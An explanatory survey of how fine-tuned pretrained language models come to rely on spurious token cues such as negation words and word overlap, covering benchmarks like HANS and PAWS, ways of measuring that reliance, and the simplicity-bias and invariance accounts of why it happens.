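# Robustness of pretrained language models to spurious token cues

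## Spurious token cues and how reliance on them is measured

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative to a film review, or toxic or harmless to an online comment. Many classifiers start from a pretrained language model, and they usually do well on test examples from the same source as their training data. Some of that success can come from relying on words that merely happen to occur with a label. In an example from *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), the word "performances" appears mostly in favourable training reviews, so a model may treat it as praise and label a review that criticises "lackluster performances" as positive.

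The word "performances" is a token cue here. A token cue is the presence of a word or word piece, or a simple count of shared words, that a model uses to predict a label. The core feature is the property that should determine the label, in this case the reviewer's opinion. A cue is spurious when its link with the label holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Researchers often use "spurious" without defining it formally, as *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out, and the existing formal definitions conflict.

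### How a classifier learns from text

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model learns by predicting tokens in large amounts of unlabelled text. Some models, such as Google's BERT, predict masked tokens in a passage, while others predict the next token. Developers then add a small output layer for a particular task and fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on labelled examples. Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining. For example, in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT models on about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs, after the models had been pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text.

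Fine-tuning normally follows empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n training texts x with labels y, the procedure looks for the model settings θ that minimize the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f is the model's prediction and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Every example has the same weight, whatever its source, so a rule that gives the right answer on most examples greatly lowers the average penalty, and the few examples where it fails raise it only slightly.

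The source of the data can matter, however. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith et al., 2021) describes a hypothetical classifier that detects a medical condition from the patient records of several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write. If a hospital that treats many cases also opens every record with the same boilerplate, the boilerplate predicts the diagnosis across the pooled records but not within any single hospital. Each hospital is an environment, meaning a source of data with its own joint distribution of text and label. Using the classifier at a new hospital involves a distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on, and the boilerplate no longer helps.

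Accuracy often falls under distribution shift. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on IMDB film reviews. The model scored 94.2% on other IMDB reviews, 82.1% on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 71.2% on Twitter posts labelled by emotion. This drop alone does not prove that the model relied on a spurious cue, since tweets differ from film reviews in many other ways.

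### Three cases from the benchmarks of 2018 and 2019

The best-known cases come from natural language inference. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For two large datasets, SNLI and the more varied MultiNLI, crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. For the SNLI premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

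Adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and crowd workers did it so often that the word became a sign of contradiction in the data. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, named such patterns annotation artifacts. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with 34% to 35% for always choosing the most common label. The instructions to workers may have contributed. In the SNLI guidelines, the sample premise described two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment mentioned animals outdoors, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment in the dataset.

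Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, and their hypothesis-only model beat the most-common-label baseline on six. To find the words responsible, they computed the share of each word w's occurrences that fall under a label l, p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w). For contradiction in SNLI, the share was 1.00 for "Nobody", 0.88 for "sleeping" and 0.84 for "no". "Sleeping" has a high share because SNLI premises are photo captions, mostly of people doing things, and a worker can contradict almost any of them by saying that the person is sleeping. The hypothesis-only model did not beat the baseline on MPE, a dataset whose makers adapted the hypotheses from existing captions.

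A second cue is word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that inference models answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. That rule fails on the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor." The cue probably got into the data because crowd workers also seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that in SNLI the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs and in only 0.2% of the others.

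Counterexamples, meaning training examples on which the cue points to the wrong label, are rare. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in MultiNLI that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could fit them with a negation cue and keep the overlap rule. Tu and colleagues found more, 727 non-entailed pairs with full overlap, but these are still less than 0.2% of the training data.

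To test for the rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. It covers three versions of the rule, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order, repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise, or repeats a complete grammatical unit of it. Each version has five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template. The vocabulary keeps every sentence plausible, so a model cannot succeed by rejecting absurd hypotheses such as a book reading a student. The four models tested in 2019 had nearly perfect accuracy where the rule gave the right answer and mostly below 10% where it gave the wrong one.

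The third case is paraphrase detection on Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of about 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora, each labeled for whether the two questions mean the same thing. Its negative examples are mostly related questions in different words. As a result, only about 1,000 pairs contain exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Models trained on this dataset tend to label any pair with high word overlap as a paraphrase, including "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

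That pair comes from PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a dataset that Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built to supply the missing examples. Their program tagged the words and names in a sentence, swapped items that had the same tag, and kept the result only if a language model rated it nearly as probable as the original. Swapping usually changes the meaning, so for sentences from Wikipedia they added pairs made by translating into German and back, which usually preserves it. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. The full set has 108,463 pairs.

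These benchmarks and the models that first did poorly on them are now dated, but researchers still use the inference data to study reliance on spurious cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again starts from a hypothesis-only model, this time built on the pretrained model ELECTRA.

### Three ways of measuring reliance

A cue can predict the label in a dataset even if a given model makes little use of it. Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on only the shuffled stop words of IMDB reviews, such as "and", "of" and "the". It reached 68.7% accuracy, where guessing yields 50%, which shows that stop words in this dataset carry some information about the label. When they instead trained BERT on the full reviews and removed everything but the stop words at test time, it reached 57.7%, which is closer to a measure of how much the model relies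 on stop words.

A challenge set, such as HANS or PAWS, is a test set built so that a known cue misleads. A model that relies on the cue will make errors in a predictable direction. A score of 50% does not always mean that a model has learned nothing, because the labels may be unbalanced. For example, only 31.3% of the PAWS pairs built from Quora are paraphrases, so a model that always labels pairs with high word overlap as paraphrases would score about 31% on them.

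A low score can also have other causes, such as hard sentences. Crowd workers reached 76% on HANS, against 92% in earlier work on MultiNLI. But their errors fell about equally on entailed and non-entailed pairs, whereas the models' errors fell almost entirely on non-entailed pairs, as the overlap rule predicts. High scores can mislead too. After McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to the training data, most models did very well on HANS. But when they left entailed passive sentences out of the added pairs, BERT scored 0% on that type, probably because it had learned a new cue that associated passive premises with non-entailment. A challenge set also covers only the cues that its makers thought of.

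**Inserting or removing the cue** while keeping the rest of the text fixed is closer to an experiment. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set. The phrase is always true, so it adds the word "not" without changing the correct label. Six models' accuracy fell by 19 to 35 percentage points on test items from the training genres.

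Most of that fall was not due to negation. Naik and colleagues also appended "and true is true", a phrase without negation that they had designed to lower word overlap. Accuracy was only 3 to 10 points lower with the negated phrase than with this one. An odd clause at the end of a sentence evidently causes much of the fall, and an insertion test without such a control would have overstated reliance on "not" several times over.

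Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) express the aim of these tests as a condition in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if some irrelevant property had taken the value z, with everything else unchanged. A model f passes if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. Producing the second text is difficult. Feder and colleagues give the example of converting American to British English, where "colors" clearly becomes "colours" but it is unclear whether "congress" should become "parliament". An editor who rewrites a sentence to avoid negation may also introduce a new cue. For some words, the condition is wrong. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) observe in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that even an ideal model must rely on negation words, because their effect on the label depends on the context.

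**Comparing accuracy where the cue agrees and disagrees with the label** requires no new text. Gururangan and colleagues called a test example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" otherwise. Three leading models of the time scored 92% to 93% on the easy part of SNLI and 69% to 73% on the hard part. The gap is consistent with reliance on artifacts, but the hard examples may be harder for unrelated reasons. The split also treats legitimate knowledge as a spurious cue. In one of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues studied, a hypothesis-only model correctly guessed that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not.

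Researchers can rule out example difficulty as the cause of an accuracy drop by creating the correlation between word and label themselves. *Neighborhood Analysis* filtered Amazon reviews so that "book" appeared with positive labels and "movie" with negative ones. RoBERTa trained on these reviews scored 95.7% on test reviews with the same skew, but 53.3% on reviews that each contained at least one of the cue words. A second copy, trained on a random sample, scored 95.6% on the latter reviews, so they were not inherently harder. This test is less realistic, however, because the skew was strong and artificial.

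### Reading a causal diagram

Whether a cue still predicts the label in a new environment depends on how the text and label were produced. A causal diagram records assumptions about that process. An arrow from variable A to variable B means that A may cause B, and a missing arrow is the stronger claim that A does not. A dashed line marks a correlation that comes instead from an unobserved common cause or from how the data were selected.

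A causal task predicts a label that arose from the text. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, site users read a product review and vote on whether it is helpful, and a model predicts the votes:

```
sentiment (Z) ────→ review text (X) ────→ helpful votes (Y)
      └ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ┘
```

Sentiment and votes can be correlated along the arrows, for instance because enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more useful reviews. They can also be correlated along the dashed line, perhaps because books attract both more positive reviews and more generous voters.

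An anticausal task predicts a label that helped to produce the text. Here a film's reviewer has an opinion, expressed as a star rating, and writes accordingly, while the genre of the film also shapes the wording:

```
star rating (Y) ────→ review text (X) ←──── film genre (Z)
      └ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ─ ┘
```

The genre causes a comedy actor's name to appear in the text. If fans of one genre give higher ratings to everything, the name predicts the rating through the dashed link. In another environment, that link may weaken or reverse while the arrows stay the same, which makes the name a misleading cue. The benchmarks above include both kinds of task. SNLI workers knew the label before they wrote the hypothesis, whereas PAWS raters judged sentences that already existed.

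### Two explanations

According to the simplicity-bias explanation, the reliance comes from the learner, because trained networks use whatever is easiest to learn, and the presence of a word is easier to learn than the relation between two sentences. If this is right, a model may follow the cue even when the core feature predicts the label better. According to the invariance explanation, the reliance comes from the training objective, because ERM pools all the data and rewards any link that lowers the average loss, whether or not the link holds in every environment. If this is right, even a learner with no preference for easy features would use the cue whenever it improved prediction on the pooled data.

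## The simplicity-bias explanation

Suppose the core feature gives the right label for every training example, while a cue gives it for only 95%. A model could minimize the training loss using the core feature alone, and adding the cue would not help. If training still produces a model that follows the cue, the cause probably lies in how the network learns. Researchers have produced this situation with artificial data. If the cue predicted the label better than the core feature, the result would not distinguish between the two explanations.

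### A weaker feature that wins

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which each input is a list of numbers, each a separate feature. For a linear feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. For a slab feature, positive and negative examples occupy alternating stretches of the number line, so a classifier needs several thresholds. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, and a feature with seven slabs needs six.

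In the most telling test, the linear feature was uninformative about the label on 10% of examples, so a classifier using only that feature could reach at most 95% accuracy. All the other features had seven slabs and predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks of six sizes reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on test data, about the most the linear feature alone allows.

To find out which features the networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. This breaks the feature's link with the label and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they shuffled the linear feature, but the predictions stayed the same when they shuffled all the slab features.

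The networks could learn the slab features. After the researchers removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not change the outcome. Accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks fitted most of the training examples on which the linear feature fails. They apparently memorized these examples as exceptions, since the fit did not carry over to new data.

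A test with images gave a similar result. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zero always above a car and one always above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

None of this data is text, though Shah and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to other domains. They proved a version of it only for a network with one hidden layer trained on data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and random noise.

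### What "simple" could mean

Applying the result to language requires a definition of "simple" that suits it. If the input is an unordered list of the words in a sentence, the shape of the decision boundary is a clear measure of simplicity. A classifier can then use "not" as a cue by giving it a single weight, but it cannot distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor" because both sentences produce the same list. The output layer of a pretrained model instead receives numbers computed by the earlier layers, and with those numbers, detecting a relation between two sentences might also require only a simple boundary.

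A feature can also be called simple because a network learns it first. Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020, as *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) recounts, that when two features were equally predictive, image networks usually relied more on the one that a linear classifier could more easily read from the untrained network. Sometimes the networks relied on a feature linearly related to the label even when a nonlinearly related feature was more predictive.

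"Simple" can also mean that a network needs few examples to learn the feature. *What they do when in doubt* (2020), a study of sequence-to-sequence networks, measured preferences between rules in this way. It added up the prediction loss on successive blocks of data, so a rule that a network learns quickly has a low total. This measure does not depend on the type of data and can directly compare two candidate rules.

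These definitions can conflict. A network might learn a feature early because the feature has large numerical values, even though another feature has an equally simple boundary.

### A proof about the order of learning

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network learns a spurious cue first in one precisely defined setting, the XOR model. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Negated sentiment has this structure. "Good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. If all four are equally common, neither the adjective nor the word "not" predicts the label by itself, so a model has to combine them.

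In the proof, every input consists of d numbers that are each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two. The third is the cue, which matches the label on all but a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining numbers are random. The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. Each batch is new, so the network cannot memorize a fixed training set.

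The weights on the cue grow exponentially at first. Once the network confidently classifies the examples where the cue is right, these examples produce little loss and learning slows, and the weights for XOR stay small. As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where the cue is right and 0% on the counterexamples. This happens with roughly the amount of data that would be enough to learn XOR without the cue.

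The last part of the proof relies on the strong assumption that the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer. The analysis of the early phase, in which the cue grows fastest, also holds when this share is constant. With a constant share, however, LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR as well, while keeping the cue in a separate group of neurons.

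Real datasets may be closer to the constant case. McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI pairs that support or contradict the overlap rule, and about 11% of those pairs contradict it. For cues like this, the proof better supports the claim that a model learns the cue first than the claim that the cue stays dominant.

### A trade-off between model cost and fit

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose an account of when a network should give up a cue. They treat learning as data compression. In their setup, a sender must transmit the labels of N texts to a receiver who already has the texts. The sender first transmits a model, then the extra information needed to recover each label. If the model gives the correct label probability p, this information takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.015 bits when p is 99%.

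The best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest on average:

$$\hat p_N = \arg\min_p \;\big[\,L(p) + N \cdot D(p)\,\big]$$

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits the model uses per example compared with the best possible prediction. L(p) is counted once, while D(p) is counted for every example.

Suppose a cue model needs 100 bits plus 0.3 extra bits per training example, while a core model needs 1,000 bits and no extra bits per example. With 1,000 training examples, the cue model needs 100 + 300 = 400 bits, fewer than the core model. With 5,000 examples, it needs 1,600 bits, more than the core model. The totals are equal when 100 + 0.3N = 1,000, so the core model needs fewer bits once N exceeds 3,000. If the cue were more reliable and the cue model needed only 0.15 extra bits per example, the switch would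 come at 6,000.

A rough calculation suggests that this need not conflict with the experiment by Shah and colleagues, even though their training set was large enough for a network to learn the slab features on their own. Their noisy linear feature gives no information about the label on 10% of examples, so relying on it takes an average of 0.1 extra bits per example to encode the labels. If a network needs n examples to learn the slabs and loses up to about 1 bit on each of them while learning, the slab model uses up to about n extra bits. At a saving of 0.1 bits per example, offsetting those bits could take 10n examples. A dataset can therefore be large enough for a network to learn a feature but too small for that feature to reduce the total number of bits.

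#### When more data harms robustness

The invented case matches what Marty and colleagues call Scenario A, in which the core model is more complex than the cue model and predicts better. In that scenario, more data makes a model more robust. In Scenario B, an even more complex model predicts better than the core model because it also uses information about the environment.

In the hospital example, the core model uses only the symptoms in a patient record. A more complex model could also use the writing style to infer which hospital the record came from, and so how common the condition is there. Its predictions would be better on the pooled records but could be worse at a new hospital.

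Suppose that this environment-specific model costs 10,000 bits and wastes none. The other two now waste 0.1 bits more than before, because the best possible prediction has improved. The total costs in bits are:

| Training examples | Cue model (100 + 0.4N) | Core model (1,000 + 0.1N) | Environment-specific model | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,100 | 10,000 | Cue |
| 10,000 | 4,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | Core |
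| 200,000 | 80,100 | 21,000 | 10,000 | Environment-specific |

A learner that prefers simple models chooses the core model when it has between 3,000 and 90,000 examples. With fewer examples, this preference leads it to rely on the cue. Within the range, the same preference keeps it from choosing the environment-specific model, but enough additional data from the same hospitals would outweigh the preference. The problem is then the objective, because the environment-specific model does predict the pooled data best.

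#### The test on coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple cue. The complex cue was a pattern at the edge of the image, taken from a set that differed between environments. It was complex because a network had to memorize the patterns to use it.

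They first estimated the complexity of each feature separately. For example, to score colour, they shuffled everything except colour in the training data, trained networks on growing amounts of it, and added up how much worse each network predicted the next block of examples than the final network did. A feature that takes few examples to learn gets a low score. From these scores they calculated the dataset size at which networks should switch features.

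They then trained networks on the original images and looked for the size at which shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976.

This is strong evidence for the account on this task, but the test used coloured digit images, not text. The networks also changed gradually around the predicted point instead of switching at once. The theory assumes that each candidate model uses a completely separate set of features, whereas words in a text overlap and interact.

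The length of training also matters. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers on artificial strings of bits. With a fixed number of training steps, adding more distinct examples sometimes slowed learning so much that final accuracy fell. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the number of steps grew with the dataset. A prediction based only on N would miss this effect.

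### Extractability in pretrained language models

Marty and colleagues suggest that during pretraining, a model already does some of the learning that complex features require, which would allow it to adopt them in fine-tuning with less labelled data.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied a closely related idea in language models, starting from two sets of findings that seemed to contradict each other. Small classifiers, called probes, can be trained to recover information such as grammatical structure from a pretrained model's internal representations, often very accurately. But after fine-tuning, the same models do badly on challenge sets and appear to rely on simple cues instead of this information.

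Lovering and colleagues hypothesize that two factors together predict how much a fine-tuned model uses a feature. The first is extractability, or how easily a probe can decode the feature from the pretrained model's representations. They measured it with probing techniques that Voita and Titov published in 2020. Because they measured it before fine-tuning, the result does not depend on which feature the model later uses.

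The second factor is the evidence in the fine-tuning data. If a cue and the core feature agree on every example, the training loss is the same whether a model uses the cue or the core feature. Counterexamples, where the two disagree, favour the core feature. Varying their number changes the strength of this evidence but not how extractable the features are after pretraining.

Lovering and colleagues found that extractability and evidence predict how much a feature influences a model's decisions. This could explain why a model may rely on word overlap even when a probe shows that it represents who paid whom in a sentence. The words that two sentences share may be easier to extract, so fine-tuning favours word overlap when the data contain few counterexamples. On this view, a core feature needs more counterexamples the harder it is to extract.

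Extractability is the most direct link between simplicity bias and token cues. It is a property of a feature in a particular pretrained model, so the simplicity-bias explanation also depends on the model. The same core feature could be hard to extract from one model and easy to extract from another. Experiments with and without masked-word pretraining can examine this possibility.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found the same preference in models fine-tuned with rewards instead of labelled answers. Extending the idea to models that learn a task from a few examples in a prompt is harder, as *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) points out.

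### Margins as an alternative cause

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) agree that the learner is at fault but reject simplicity as the reason. In their main experiment, the cue and the core feature are both linear, so they are equally simple under a definition of simplicity based on the shape of the decision boundary.

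Each input has 300 numbers:

$$x = [\,B \cdot z,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

The label y is +1 or −1, and the second number is the label itself. The cue z equals the label on 90% of training examples and is multiplied by the factor B = 10. The remaining 298 numbers, δ, are random noise. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time. Accuracy was 100% on the training data but below 40% on the test data, even though the inputs included the label. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not raise test accuracy above chance.

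The explanation involves the margin, y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct and larger when the model is more confident. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as margins grow but never reaches zero. Earlier mathematical work showed that, for a linear model that can separate the classes, this drives the weights toward the direction of the max-margin solution, which uses the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

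Keeping the weights small favours the cue because its values are ten times as large as the core feature's. A weight of 0.1 on the cue produces a margin of 1 wherever the cue is right, but the core feature would need a weight of 1 to produce the same margin.

The cue gives the wrong answer on the counterexamples, but the model can use the noise inputs to memorize them. Each counterexample has its own random numbers, and weights that match those numbers raise its margin in proportion to the number of noise inputs. These weights also disturb other examples, but that effect grows only with the square root of the number of noise inputs. With enough noise inputs, following the cue and memorizing the exceptions therefore takes less weight than relying on the core feature.

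Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the core feature under three conditions. Counterexamples must make up less than a tenth of the data, there must be enough noise inputs relative to the number of counterexamples, and B must be large enough. The proof does not require the model to have more weights than training examples, a condition other researchers had linked to reliance on cues.

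They also object more generally that simplicity bias describes what a network learns early in training, and does not by itself explain why a better feature fails to take over later. This is a good objection to accounts based only on the order of learning, but it has less force against the compression account, which predicts the feature a network ends up using for a given amount of data. A defender of simplicity bias could reply that large values make a feature easier to learn, so the experiment still shows a preference for the easy feature. This reply works only if "simple" means "easy to learn" rather than describing the shape of the boundary.

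The theorem about max-margin solutions and the finding by Shah and colleagues can both be correct despite their apparent conflict, because they concern different types of model. The theorem covers linear models. Shah and colleagues trained networks that could draw nonlinear boundaries, and found that these networks used the simplest feature even though a boundary combining the linear and slab features would have had a larger margin. Neither result shows what happens in a large pretrained language model.

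#### Changing the loss

If the pursuit of large margins causes the problem, a different loss should reduce it. Puli and colleagues tested four losses that push all examples towards the same margin. One of them adds a penalty on large outputs to the usual loss:

$$\ell(x,y) = \log\!\big(1+e^{-y f(x)}\big) + \lambda\, f(x)^2$$

A model that follows the cue has larger margins on examples where the cue is right than on the counterexamples, while a model that uses only the core feature has the same margin on every example. For the linear task with fewer input dimensions than examples, equal margins are provably possible only if the model ignores the cue and the noise completely.

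One of their tests used text from CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The label is correlated with mentions of demographic groups, such as religions, and these mentions act as token cues. The researchers divided the comments into 16 groups by label and type of mention and reported accuracy on the worst group. Ordinary training reached 60.1%, and the four new losses reached 67.8% to 69.9%.

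The researchers tuned the models behind those figures using information about the groups. Without that information, ordinary training reached 60.7% and the new losses reached between 65.6% and 67.8%. Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with more weight on the first model's errors, fell from 69.9% to 53.4%.

The loss function therefore affects how much models rely on token cues in text. But each figure is an average of only two training runs, and even with the best loss, models misclassified about 30% of the worst group. The theory also assumes that the text fully determines the label, which is doubtful for toxicity because people often disagree about what is toxic.

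### When simplicity bias helps

If the learner is the cause, changing the training procedure should change which feature a model uses. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. An optimizer uses the loss to update the weights. In a simplified network without nonlinear steps, gradient descent learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Muon rescales each update so that the network learns all features at the same speed.

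The researchers treat this one-by-one learning as a form of simplicity bias and tested its effects on handwritten digits. Each training image also contained one lit pixel whose position depended on the digit, so a network could classify the image by either the digit's shape or the pixel's position. They then tested the networks on images in which the shape and the pixel indicated different digits. The network trained with SGD more often classified these images by shape, and the one trained with Muon more often classified them by the pixel.

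The result depended on the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature, and SGD produced the more robust network. SGD concentrated on the pixel when it was bright, and Muon did better. Simplicity bias was therefore harmful only when the cue was the stronger feature.

This comparison also separates two meanings of "simple", one based on the shape of the decision boundary and the other on the strength of the signal. Detecting a lit pixel takes only one threshold, while recognizing a handwritten digit is much more complicated. If boundary shape mattered most, SGD would favour the pixel even when it is faint. Signal strength mattered more, as it did with the factor B in the margin experiment. Text has no obvious equivalent of brightness. Word frequency might play a similar role, but Dragutinović and colleagues did not test this.

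Batch size may also matter. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that training on the full dataset at every step favours the cue, while using small random batches favours the core feature. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour. Their theory assumes the network already contains separate parts for the cue and the core feature, so it explains which part grows but not how the parts arise.

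### Measuring simplicity in advance

An explanation based on simplicity is circular if researchers can identify the simple feature only by checking which one the model used. Some formal treatments have this problem. Li and colleagues define a shortcut by comparing a trained model's errors on examples where two features conflict, so researchers cannot use their definition to predict which feature a model will use.

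Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, do give a condition that seems to allow predictions. If a share α of the training examples supports the cue, they prove in a simplified model that networks learn the cue first when

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^{c}$$

where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the cue and the core feature. With α = 0.95, the cue needs to be about 11% stronger than the core feature. But they deliberately leave "strength" without a strict definition and treat both values as unknown, so nobody can check the condition on a real dataset without first choosing a measure.

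Other measures of simplicity can be calculated from the rule itself, before a network is trained. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. A rule that looks at one bit has a sensitivity of 1, and the XOR of two bits has a sensitivity of 2. Transformers prefer rules with low sensitivity, and the researchers used this preference to lead the models to a wrong rule. When the training inputs contained random errors, the transformers settled on a rule that scored about as well as the correct one on such inputs but failed on clean ones. The sensitivity of "this review is favourable" is much harder to calculate, because no one can write that property down as a rule over words.

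The cost estimates by Marty and colleagues and the extractability scores by Lovering and colleagues are also obtained before the result they are supposed to predict. Both require a researcher to name the cue and the core feature first. The cost estimates also need data in which each feature varies independently, and a probe needs examples labelled for the feature it tests. These methods can therefore test the explanation for known cues such as word overlap, but cannot find unknown cues in a new dataset.

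There is still no agreed definition of a feature's simplicity. Paren lists seven, including the number of parameters a model needs to learn the feature and how easily a linear probe can extract it before training. He notes that the measure from Shah and colleagues is hard to apply outside toy data. He expects the measures to agree in most practical cases because they all reflect how much information is needed to describe a feature. The faint pixel is an exception that was constructed deliberately.

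The type of network matters too. In Paren's experiments, transformers handled noisy features better than plain fully connected networks, but had more trouble with complex features that predicted the label well. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the architecture. Still, a measure that ignores the network may rank features correctly for one model and wrongly for another. Extractability takes the model into account, so it is the better candidate for predicting which token cues a given language model will follow.

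## The invariance explanation

In the main experiments of Shah et al. and Puli et al., the core feature gave the right label for every training example. It is less reliable in real text, because reviewers can be ironic, annotators disagree, and a short comment may not contain enough information to determine its label. A cue can then predict the label better than the core feature does across the pooled training data.

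Pooling the data removes the record of which source each example came from, so ERM cannot detect whether the cue's link with the label varies between sources. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem with handwritten digits collected from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, a popular dataset based on this collection, shuffled the images so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers, which discarded the information about which patterns hold for every writer.

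### A two-environment example

Suppose a task has two equally common labels, positive and negative. The core feature agrees with the label in 80% of texts, both in the two training environments and at test. The cue agrees with the label in 95% of texts in the first training environment, 75% in the second and 10% at test. The training environments are equally large, so the cue is right in 85% of the pooled training data. Given the label, the two features are independent, so an error in one gives no information about whether the other is wrong.

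Multiplying these rates gives the share of texts in each case:

| Core feature | Cue | Share of pooled training data | Share of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 68% | 8% |
| Right | Wrong | 12% | 72% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3% | 18% |

When both features point to the same label, that label is the best prediction on the pooled data. When they disagree, the cue is right more often than the core feature (17% of all texts versus 12%). The best pooled predictor therefore always predicts the label the cue points to. It is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate at test, while the core feature alone would be 80% accurate in both.

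The calculation covers every rule based on the two features and assumes unlimited data. Each feature has two values, so neither is simpler. A learner with no preference for simple features would still follow the cue.

The same thing happens if the model predicts probabilities. The best predictor on the pooled data assigns 96% probability to the cue's label when the features agree and 59% when they disagree. Its average loss there is 0.46 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for the best predictor that uses only the core feature. At test, the pooled predictor's loss rises to 1.76 bits, worse than the 1 bit it would get by always predicting 50%.

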